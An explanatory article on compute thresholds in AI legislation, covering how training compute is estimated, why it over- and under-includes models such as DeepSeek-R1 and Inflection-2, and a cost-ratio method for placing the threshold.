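# Over-inclusion and under-inclusion in setting training-compute thresholds for AI models

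## What a compute threshold is and the two errors it can make

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train an AI model, above which a law places extra duties on the model's developer. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all have one. Legislators want to single out the models that could do harm on a large scale, but nobody can measure how dangerous a model is before it exists. The laws use training computation as a proxy because it is much easier to determine. Computation is only loosely related to danger, so the laws cover some harmless models and may miss some dangerous ones.

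*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) supports using training compute as a proxy for risk because more compute tends to produce more capable models, which can do more damage when they fail or someone misuses them. A developer can also calculate the amount of compute before training starts, and outsiders can check it. The paper still calls compute an imperfect proxy and recommends using it only as a first filter to decide which models get a closer look.

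### Training compute and how to estimate it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step such as a multiplication. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. The car's speed would then correspond to the number of operations a chip can do per second.

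For language models there is a simple rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the numerical values inside the model that training adjusts. D is the number of tokens in the training data, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, which adds four.

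For example, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, so its training compute was about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the 10^26 that the American states use.

N has to be the number of *active* parameters, which are those used to process a given token. Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its parameters for every token, but many newer models have a "mixture of experts" design, which sends each token through only a small part of the network. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the EU line. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25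 and wrongly place the model well over it.

Developers choose both N and D before a training run begins, so they can usually tell in advance whether it will cross a threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give as a reason for using compute that it combines model size and data size into one number that is reasonably easy to estimate. The Commission's worked examples fit the formula. One, reproduced in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP for a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens.

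The other way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by how long they ran and how fast they actually worked. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that speed, training Llama 3.1 405B would have taken about 200,000 A100s running for a week. Real chips run well below their rated speed, so the estimate has to include a discount, which anyone outside the company that trained the model must partly guess.

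The rule of thumb covers only pre-training, the long first run on a huge body of data. Developers then refine the model with further training, which also counts under the laws. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for leaving it out, partly because it usually came to around 1% of the pre-training compute and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of. That share is harder to estimate for newer models that developers train specifically to reason. Erben, Negele and colleagues note in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, that apart from DeepSeek, none of the companies building such models had shared detailed information on how they divide their compute. So 6 × N × D is best treated as a minimum. The later training could push a model at 90% of the threshold over it, but hardly matters for one already at four times the threshold.

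### The lines in law

| Law | Line | Status in December 2026 | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Duties apply since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Presumption of "systemic risk": notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 | Reports to the federal government on training plans, security and safety tests |
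| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a transparency report at release, report critical safety incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California, with 72 hours to report most incidents |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | More than 10^26 operations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

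The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, still sets the presumption at 10^25. The same article requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and an undated Commission factsheet, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, lists the number as under review. Since August, the Commission has been able to enforce the threshold by fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

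In the United States, the states have taken over from the federal government in setting compute thresholds. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the first one, and President Trump revoked the order on returning to office. A federal order that sets up a voluntary regime for frontier models has no numerical threshold and leaves the choice to the director of the National Security Agency, according to the law firm Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. California kept Biden's figure of 10^26 in SB 53 (AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025), and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition almost word for word. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes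 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed with its own law in July. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out its audits as the significant step beyond the other two laws.

The EU's threshold creates a presumption that a provider can contest, and the Commission can also designate models below it. The state laws instead use their threshold to define a "frontier model" as any broadly trained, general-purpose model above 10^26 operations, whether or not it is close to the most advanced of its time. The heaviest duties in those laws fall only on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

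### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

Legal theorists named this kind of misfit long before anyone proposed a compute threshold. The American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer gave the standard account in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). In his account, a rule has a factual part, which picks out the cases it governs, and a justification, which is the goal that led someone to make the rule. The factual part is a generalisation about which cases matter for that goal, so it has exceptions.

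Schauer's example is a restaurant that bans dogs because dogs tend to annoy the customers. The ban is over-inclusive because its wording covers cases that its goal gives no reason to cover, such as a quiet, well-trained dog that would have annoyed nobody. It is also under-inclusive because it misses cases that the goal does give a reason to cover, such as a customer who shouts through dinner. Most rules, like this one, are both over-inclusive and under-inclusive.

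Schauer argues that a doorman who lets in a quiet dog because it won't annoy the customers, and decides every other case the same way, is no longer applying a rule about dogs. A rule has to hold even where it fits badly, and in return people can know beforehand how it will apply to them. That predictability is useful to an AI developer about to spend a very large sum on a training run. It also means that any threshold will misclassify some models, so finding one such model doesn't show that the threshold is a bad one.

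In addition to the 10^25 FLOP threshold, the Commission's guidelines use a much lower one, 10^23 FLOP, to indicate which models count as general-purpose. A model trained only to transcribe speech, using 10^24 FLOP, is above the lower threshold and produces text, but the guidelines do not count it as general-purpose because it can do only one narrow task. They also include a model that falls short of the criterion if it is exceptionally capable across a wide range of tasks. The Commission therefore expects this threshold to err in both directions and leaves some room for judgement.

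Statisticians call these errors false positives and false negatives. If "positive" means that the rule covers a model, a false positive is a harmless model above the line, and a false negative is a dangerous model below it. Over-inclusion is the rule's tendency to produce false positives, and under-inclusion is its tendency to produce false negatives. The statistical terms are useful because false positives and false negatives can be counted.

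### Counting the errors: an invented example

Suppose there are 200 models in the world and 10 of them are dangerous, meaning they pose the risk the law is meant to address. The threshold covers 40 models, including 8 of the dangerous ones. The other 32 covered models are false positives, and the 2 dangerous models below the threshold are false negatives. The remaining 158 models are harmless and correctly left out.

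Now move the line.

| Position of the line | Models covered | Dangerous models covered | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | 15 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Original | 40 | 8 | 32 | 2 |
| Lowered | 100 | 10 | 90 | 0 |

The exact error counts at the raised and lowered thresholds depend on where the dangerous models fall, but the direction of change does not. Raising a threshold can only remove models from coverage. Each model removed is either harmless, which eliminates a false positive, or dangerous, which adds a false negative. Lowering the threshold does the reverse. If no dangerous model lies between the old threshold and a higher one, raising it eliminates false positives without adding false negatives. But no move can reduce both errors at once, which would require a better proxy or a further test in addition to compute.

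This threshold can look terrible or quite good, depending on which error rate is reported. Of the 40 models it covers, 32 (80%) are harmless. Those 32 are only about 17% of the 190 harmless models in the example. The first figure is so high mainly because dangerous models are rare in the example, and even a fairly good filter for something rare will catch mostly harmless cases.

Adding the two errors together doesn't help much either. The original line makes 34 errors and the raised one 15. A line so high that it covered no model would make only 10, so by this measure it would be best to have no law. Hardly anyone would accept this, since missing a dangerous model can do far more harm than burdening a harmless one with paperwork.

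The example also assumes that the regulator has a list of which models are dangerous, which no regulator has. Part of the difficulty is that the risk from models at any given level of compute is still uncertain, as Heim and Koessler stress. But even a regulator who knew everything about all 200 models could not make the list without knowing what the law is for, and the laws are less clear on this than one might expect.

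Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, reprinted in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. On that reading, a model that was among the most advanced two years ago and has since fallen far behind is a false positive, even if it is just as dangerous as before. But the recital also covers models with a significant impact on the EU market because of their reach, so a mediocre model with an enormous number of users could be a false negative.

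California's SB 53 has several aims. It is meant to track the frontier of research and alert the public to serious risks from "the very most advanced artificial intelligence systems", while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. The legislature's findings concede that models from those smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risk too, and that this may call for more legislation. Suppose a small company uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the law's threshold, to train a model that can give expert-level help with a biological weapon. Excluding that model is an under-inclusion error if the purpose of SB 53 is to prevent catastrophes, but not if the purpose is to watch the leading developers and leave other dangers to other laws.

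Erben and colleagues say that which models a threshold should capture is hard to settle on purely scientific grounds, because the answer depends on the goals of the regulation. They suggest using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If the goal in the invented example were to capture the 20 most advanced models, and all 20 were among the 40 that the original line covers, the line would produce 20 false positives and no false negatives, instead of 32 and 2. The counts differ only because the purpose changed, so neither error can be counted until a law states its purpose.

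## Why training compute misclassifies models in both directions

According to Heim and Koessler, training compute correlates with a model's loss, loss correlates with its capabilities, and capabilities correlate with the risk it poses. A regulator who estimates risk from compute is therefore exposed to the error in all three correlations. The first is very strong, the second is much weaker, and nobody has properly measured the third.

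### From compute to loss

A language model learns by guessing the next token in a text, and its loss measures how badly it guesses. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln p. The model's overall loss is the average over a large body of text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit of loss), and one that always gave it a probability of one would have a loss of zero.

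Loss falls so regularly as models grow that researchers speak of scaling laws. The best-known one, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, has this form:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to a set of trial runs, and E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. Such laws can fit extremely well. One in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) accounts for 99.7% of the variation in loss across 116 training runs, with a typical error of 0.01 nats. Those runs were controlled experiments. Models from different developers scatter more, but larger runs still clearly reach a lower loss in a plot of 231 language models that Erben and colleagues reproduce.

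The formula also shows how a developer can waste compute. Training compute depends only on the product of N and D, but loss also depends on how the developer splits the compute between them. BLOOM, which an international group of researchers released in 2022, had 176 billion parameters but was trained on only about 366 billion tokens. With the constants from the 2022 paper, a model with 17 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens would have reached the same loss with a little over a third of the compute. BLOOM is far below every legal threshold, but a developer who splits a much bigger training run as badly could cross a threshold without getting the capabilities that usually come with that much compute.

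### From loss to capability

Regulators care about whether a model can break into a computer network or help someone make a pathogen, not about its loss itself, and loss predicts such abilities only under certain conditions. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss corresponds to capability across different model sizes and architectures, as long as the training data stays the same. When it does, formulas can predict capability closely. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), they account for about 99% of the variation in benchmark accuracy.

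Performance on individual tasks is often less predictable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, performance fell as loss improved, went up and down, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. Small details of the experiment could also affect the results. On a test of common-sense questions, one research group's models improved steadily while another's did not, although both groups had used some of the same training data.

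Most of these were small models, so the 39% is not an estimate of how often the largest models surprise their developers. It is still a bad sign for thresholds, because regulators worry about dangerous capabilities on individual tasks, and averaging over many tasks hides the irregularities in each one.

Loss is informative when models share identical training data, but that condition also fails in practice because every developer has its own data. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides the best measurement of the remaining correlation. It covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning. It estimates how much of the difference in scores came from compute, from methods shared across the field, from the developer's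 own methods, and from factors specific to each model.

Compute accounted for 32% of the variation across all the models and 45% among those of ten major developers. With everything else equal, ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, which would take a model from 50% to about 69%. But everything else was far from equal. Even after allowing for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. On a set of hard mathematics problems the ratio was 186. The EU's threshold and the American ones differ by a factor of only 10, so the spread in efficiency can easily swamp the difference between them. (Some of it presumably reflects post-training, because Mertens and colleagues calculated compute as 6 × N × D.)

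In the same work, compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, meaning the highest-scoring models of their time. The researchers took the best model from the start of their period, Llama 2 70B, and the best from the end, GPT-4.5, and estimated how much of each one's score came from compute. The result is good evidence that no model reached the frontier without an enormous training run, but it provides little evidence about how well compute sorts the many models near a threshold.

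*Models over 1e25 FLOP*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates the undisclosed training compute of some models from their benchmark scores. When Epoch's researchers tested this method on models whose compute they knew, their estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5. This is a much tighter relationship than the one Mertens and colleagues found, partly because Epoch used only models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. Even so, two of the test models were below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP but scored like models above it. Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP but scored like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25, and Llama 3 70B used 6.3 × 10^24 but scored like one trained with 2 × 10^25.

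### From capability to risk

More capable models can do more harm, but Heim and Koessler point out that the actual harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well society copes with attacks and accidents. Some risks fall as models improve, because a more accurate model makes fewer mistakes. Heim and Koessler think it is currently impossible to say whether this reduction outweighs the greater potential for harm.

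Cohere, which develops language models and so has an interest in how governments regulate them, adds training data, safety training and place of use to the list. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) compares judging a model by its compute to judging the danger of electricity by its wattage, without asking whether it is going to a refrigerator or a dangling live wire.

Two models could have the same training compute and the same skills and still pose very different risks, for example in cybersecurity. In July 2026 the British and American government testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, examined Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to let anyone download it. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone directed it to and gave it initial access, according to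 The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. How much harm follows depends on how many such networks exist, who wants to get into them, and how the model is released. UK AISI sees downloadable models as an added risk because they lack safeguards comparable to those of closed models, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026) reports.

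A rough calculation shows how much less well compute could predict risk than capability. If compute accounts for 32% of the variation in capability, the correlation between them is about 0.57. Suppose capability correlates with risk at 0.7, a number invented for illustration. If the errors in the two relationships are independent, the correlation between compute and risk is the product of these correlations, or about 0.4. Compute would then account for only about 16% of the variation in risk.

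### How harmless models end up above the threshold

Training compute can overstate a model's capabilities because the training was wasteful, as with BLOOM, or because of how the compute is counted. Developers sometimes merge two separately trained models into one. Erben and colleagues warn that the compute of both could count towards the total even though the merged model's capabilities don't rise in proportion.

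Age is probably a more common cause of over-inclusion. A model's training compute stays the same while newer models overtake it. Epoch's list from about mid-2025 has 33 models that its researchers believe exceeded 10^25 FLOP. They include two models from 2023, the original GPT-4, at about 2.1 × 10^25, and Inflection-2, whose developer reported 1.0 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues think the EU threshold captures previous-generation models that probably don't pose systemic risks. That is hard to dispute for Inflection-2, because a model that posed no special danger when it was new doesn't develop one as it ages.

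A threshold can also catch models whose compute went into something other than dangerous skills. Epoch thinks the video generators Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3 are probably above 10^25 FLOP, although it had to guess from the quality of their videos and the resources of their developers. A video generator can produce convincing fakes, but its compute is no sign that it can help anyone make a weapon. Cohere similarly argues that a model needs more compute for every language it learns, so a developer that wants to serve speakers of many languages may cross a threshold sooner. Cohere builds multilingual models itself, but its point is right, because a threshold counts an operation spent on learning Swahili the same as one spent on learning virology.

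### How dangerous models end up below it

A model's capabilities can improve without any increase in the compute that counts towards the threshold. The simplest way is to improve the training data. Removing duplicates and low-quality text lets a model learn as much from fewer tokens. Erben and colleagues cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on a school mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after extra training on high-quality artificial data. The extra training used about 2% as much compute as the original training. Small models improved in this way still seem less flexible across subjects than larger ones.

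In a larger example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports that, in its internal tests, the base version of V4.1-Flash performs on a par with the company's larger V4-Pro, with at most a third as many active parameters (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026). DeepSeek credits better data for part of the improvement. The parameter counts for the two V4 models below come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and the 6 × N × D rule gives the amount of training data each model would need to reach a threshold.

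| Model | Active parameters | Tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP | Tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 45 trillion | 450 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 34 trillion | 340 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 13 billion | 128 trillion | 1,280 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | up to 16 billion | 104 trillion | 1,040 trillion |

V4-Pro could be on either side of the EU threshold. It is almost certainly below the American thresholds, because to reach 10^26 FLOP in pre-training it would have needed about 23 times as much data as V3's 14.8 trillion tokens. CAISI nevertheless rated it about level with OpenAI's GPT-5, some eight months behind the best American models (Digital Today, 2026). V4.1-Flash is very probably below the EU threshold.

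#### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token, which contain more information than the text alone. In a 2025 article written with Google DeepMind staff, Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the teacher's training compute.

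When a student model learns from a teacher model, most policies count only the compute used to train the student, although much of what the student learns comes from the teacher's training. The rules differ on a closely related technique, in which one model writes training text for another. The EU counts the compute used to generate the text, but Biden's executive order did not. For Microsoft's phi-4, the compute used to generate the text would have amounted to about a quarter of the pre-training compute.

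Distillation can produce a student model that is as capable as models above the compute threshold, even though its own training compute falls below it. This is less worrying when the same company owns the teacher model, because the regulator will at least know about the teacher. Knowing about the teacher doesn't help when a company outside the regulator's reach distils someone else's model.

#### Reasoning training and other post-training

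Developers improve a model after pre-training in many ways, such as training it on examples of good answers. Heim and Koessler cite estimates from 2023 that these methods can improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would. These gains cause misclassification when they are uneven, so that one model improves much more than another with similar training compute. If every model instead gained the equivalent of 10 times its training compute, the ranking of models by compute would stay the same, and a regulator could account for the gains by setting the threshold lower.

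Reasoning training made the gains from additional compute very uneven. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers, so the model learns to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. The reasoning training probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and Epoch thinks that using the same amount for further pre-training would have achieved almost nothing.

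If GPQA scores rose with compute at the rate that Mertens and colleagues found for MMLU-Pro, achieving the same improvement with ordinary compute would have taken about 40 times as much. This is twice the top of the earlier range, but it is only a rough estimate because the two tests differ. Epoch is also not certain that GPT-4o was the starting point for o1. And the version of o1 in the comparison used a lot of computation on each answer, so its training can't account for all of the improvement.

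DeepSeek-R1 is a clearer example of a model that a 10^25 FLOP threshold misses than OpenAI's o1, which was probably above the threshold anyway. DeepSeek made R1 in January 2025 by adding reasoning training to DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* (2025) puts the pre-training at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and reconstructs the rest from DeepSeek's papers. The main reinforcement learning phase had about 8,000 steps. If each step used 1,024 questions, with 64 attempts per question and about 4,000 tokens per attempt, the model produced some 2 trillion tokens. At 8 operations per active parameter for each token, that phase used 6 × 10^23 FLOP. A second phase of unknown size might have used as much again. The total is therefore about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, although the number of questions per step is a guess and could be twice the true figure.

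DeepSeek published scores for both R1 and o1 on 11 benchmarks, and o1 scored higher on 6 of them. Two models of nearly equal ability were therefore on opposite sides of the EU threshold. If o1's capabilities justified the EU's extra duties, then R1's did too, though the scores don't prove that R1 was dangerous.

Including reasoning training in the legal total doesn't solve this, because the law counts every operation equally, while an operation of reasoning training can improve a model far more than one more operation of pre-training.

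#### Computation at the time of use

A model also uses computation every time it answers, which is called inference. Letting a model think for longer, or make several attempts and pick the best, can improve its answers without further training. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one go, but might need only 10^24 in one that uses more inference. None of the laws and policies in its comparison imposes a duty based on inference.

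*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues for including inference compute in any measure of performance, because developers can trade training compute for it. But a developer can't know in advance how much inference compute a customer will use. Tools raise the same problem, and like inference compute, they can improve a model's performance without changing its training compute. OpenAI's o3 did significantly better with tools than without them, according to Epoch. Anthropic's Claude Code makes an ordinary Claude model much better at programming by giving it access to external tools and databases.

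#### Specialised biology models

Some AI models, such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, work with proteins or DNA instead of ordinary language. Heim and Koessler report that such tools typically need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, and that data quality matters much more. Around mid-2025, Epoch searched for biology models above 10^25 FLOP and found none.

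Biden's order, since revoked, dealt with this through a separate, lower threshold for biological models. The American state laws don't cover a specialised biology model for two reasons, because it is too small and because it isn't general-purpose. Lowering the general threshold would solve only the first problem. If such a model could help someone design a pathogen, missing it would be an under-inclusion error for any law that aims to prevent biological catastrophes.

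### Harms that no compute threshold was meant to catch

Critics of compute thresholds often point to harm from very simple software. In *Bigger Might Not Be Better*, van der Geest (2025), of the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19, describes an algorithm that the Dutch tax agency used to look for benefits fraud. The program was fairly simple. It used factors such as dual nationality and income, and it wrongly flagged many people from minorities and low-income families. Unjust debt collection, family separations and suicides followed. Van der Geest concludes that harm is not inherently tied to a model's compute.

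Biased hiring software can do harm even if it took little compute to train, which is a good argument against relying on compute thresholds alone. But it isn't an example of under-inclusion. Drunk drivers can kill people at low speed, but that doesn't make a speed limit under-inclusive, because other laws deal with drunk driving. Heim and Koessler similarly want rules about the use of AI to deal with discrimination in hiring, education and public services, however much compute the software took. The EU AI Act has separate chapters on prohibited and high-risk uses, and if those are too weak, the remedy is to strengthen them. Lowering the compute threshold far enough to cover a biased hiring program would bring in practically every model in existence and still not address the bias.

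A useful test is whether the duties above the threshold would have targeted the harm. Testing a model for its ability to help with cyberattacks would not have helped the Dutch families, but a regulator would want that testing for a small model that can break into company networks.

Cohere complains that thresholds distract from misinformation and bias, but these harms are harder to classify. Failing to cover a small model that spread them to a vast number of users might count as under-inclusion in the EU, where reach matters, but not under a law that is only about catastrophes.

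### Is a rough correlation good enough?

The best-known criticism of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). It calls existing thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She argues that nobody can reliably predict which abilities appear at which scale, and that small models now routinely outperform much larger ones. Hooker led Cohere's research lab at the time, and Cohere's paper draws heavily on her essay, so the two papers are not independent sources.

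The results of Lourie and colleagues support her claim about prediction. Her examples of small models beating large ones are more mixed, because she compares parameter counts rather than compute. In one example, Llama 3 8B beats Falcon 180B with about a fifth of the training compute. Llama used 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, while Falcon used 3.8 × 10^24, based on about 3.5 trillion training tokens. In another, Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM. But BLOOM used only about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly half as much as Llama 3 8B, so a small model from 2024 could beat it without using compute more efficiently.

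Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, raised a different objection that same year in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. He points out that American law regulates banks partly by size, but banks generally want to grow, so they don't try very hard to stay small. Compute, by contrast, is a cost, so AI developers always want to get the same result with less of it, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. Ball is right about developers behind the frontier. Developers at the frontier have so far used their savings for even bigger training runs: the compute of the top-scoring models in the data of Mertens and colleagues grew about 5,000-fold in roughly two years. Efficiency gains may even favour the biggest spenders, since *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that many of them are useful only at large scale.

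Heim and Koessler reply to Hooker that even a very crude proxy is good enough for a first filter. It only has to exclude the great majority of models, which are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm, and closer examination of the rest can then determine what each developer has to do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise advises against using training compute alone, partly because it doesn't reflect how people distribute and use a model.

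Treating the threshold as a first filter is a convincing answer to over-inclusion. If the filter picks up Inflection-2, someone can examine it, find nothing alarming and clear it. It is a much weaker answer to under-inclusion, because a model that the filter misses normally isn't examined at all. The EU can designate a model below its threshold, but only if someone notices it first. The answer therefore depends on dangerous models rarely being far below the threshold. In 2024, Heim and Koessler considered this a safe assumption because they thought post-training was unlikely to let a model catch up with others that had orders of magnitude more compute.

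DeepSeek-R1 cast doubt on the assumption within a year. Epoch estimates GPT-4o's compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so if o1 did build on GPT-4o, R1 matched o1 with about a tenth of the compute. Reasoning training helped, as did better architecture and perhaps better data. But R1's compute was only a factor of 2.5 below the EU threshold. Heim and Koessler had suggested that regulators might leave a safety margin of about an order of magnitude for future post-training, which would have covered R1. A threshold can still safely exclude a model with a thousandth of the compute of the largest ones, unless it is a specialised tool, but it can no longer separate models whose compute is within a factor of ten or so of each other.

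The developers with the most compute still seem to produce the models with the newest dangerous skills. In tests of Kimi K3, the leading American models took full control of their target in 20 of 41 hacking tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. But by July 2026, downloadable models had matched the cybersecurity skills that frontier models had about four months earlier. A first filter based on compute therefore still works reasonably well for a law meant to give early warning of new capabilities, but if the law is meant to cover every model with a given dangerous capability, the filter works for only a few months after that capability first appears.

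## Setting the line when the two errors cost different amounts

Legislators who set a compute threshold have to decide how many harmless models to cover in order to catch one dangerous model, and that depends on how bad each error is. Computer scientists have a simple rule for such decisions, which gives the best threshold if legislators can estimate how danger rises with compute.

### The cost-ratio rule

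The rule comes from research on programs that sort cases into two classes. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve a credit card payment. The bank can be right to refuse a very large payment that is probably legitimate, because the loss from fraud would be much greater than the annoyance to an honest customer.

Three quantities matter for a compute threshold:

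- p is the chance that a model with a given amount of training compute is dangerous.
- b is the cost of covering a harmless model.
- h is the expected harm that covering a dangerous model averts, minus the cost of covering it.

If the law covers a model, the expected loss is (1 − p) × b, because the burden is wasted only when the model is harmless. If the law leaves the model out, the expected loss is p × h. Covering it is therefore better when

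p × h > (1 − p) × b

which is the same as

p > b / (b + h)

For example, if b is $1 million and h is $99 million, the law should cover every model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous, even though about 99 of every 100 models just above that cut-off would be harmless.

The rule can also be written as p / (1 − p) > b / h. The left side is the odds that the model is dangerous, and the right side is the error-cost ratio. Only the ratio matters, so a legislator doesn't need to put a price on a human life. The legislator only has to say how many harmless models are worth burdening to avoid missing one dangerous model.

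h is the harm prevented minus the cost of coverage, and Elkan shows how easily people get this kind of calculation wrong. A well-known set of German credit data came with a table of costs in which refusing a loan to a good customer cost 1 and refusing a bad customer cost nothing. But a bank that refuses a loan has the same amount of money either way, so the two costs should be equal. Similarly, a developer has to fill in the same forms whether or not its model is dangerous. Suppose covering any model costs $1 million and covering a dangerous one prevents $1.5 million of harm. Then h is $0.5 million and the cut-off is 67%. Without the subtraction, the cut-off would be 40%. The mistake hardly matters when the harm is thousands of times the cost.

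The rule sets a cut-off for the chance that a model is dangerous, which gives a single compute threshold only if that chance rises with compute. This may not hold for specialised biology models, which is a reason to give them a separate threshold, as Biden's executive order did. If larger models can also do more damage, h rises with compute too, which makes a single threshold easier to justify.

### A worked example

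Nobody has measured how the chance of danger rises with compute, so the curve in this example is invented. Suppose p follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and rises from near zero to near one:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−3(x − 27)))

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, so a model trained with 10^25 FLOP has x = 25. The 27 is the midpoint, where a model is as likely to be dangerous as not. The 3 is the slope, so ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of danger by e^3, or about 20.

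On this curve the odds of danger are e^(3(x − 27)). Setting them equal to the error-cost ratio and solving for x gives the position of the line:

x = 27 + ln(b/h) / 3

With a ratio of 1/100, the logarithm is −4.6 and the line is at 10^25.5, or about 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP. With a ratio of 1/1000, it is at 10^24.7, or 5 × 10^24. So two people who agree about the risk but disagree by a factor of ten about how much worse one error is than the other would put the line on opposite sides of the EU's threshold of 10^25.

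A tenfold change in the cost ratio moves the line by only a factor of about 6, and changes to the curve can move it further. Moving the midpoint from 10^27 to 10^26 lowers the line tenfold at any cost ratio. At a cost ratio of 1/100, halving the slope, which makes compute a weaker predictor of danger, lowers the line from 10^25.5 to 10^23.9. When missing a dangerous model is the more serious error, a weaker predictor therefore calls for a lower line and much more over-inclusion.

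#### Uncertainty about where danger begins

The example so far assumes the regulator knows the midpoint. Suppose the regulator instead thinks the midpoint is equally likely to be 10^26 or 10^28 FLOP. The chance that a model is dangerous is then the average of two curves. At 10^27 FLOP it is still 50%, but at 10^25 it rises from 0.25% to 2.4%, and at 10^29 it falls from 99.75% to 97.6%. The averaged curve is flatter, which changes where the best line falls.

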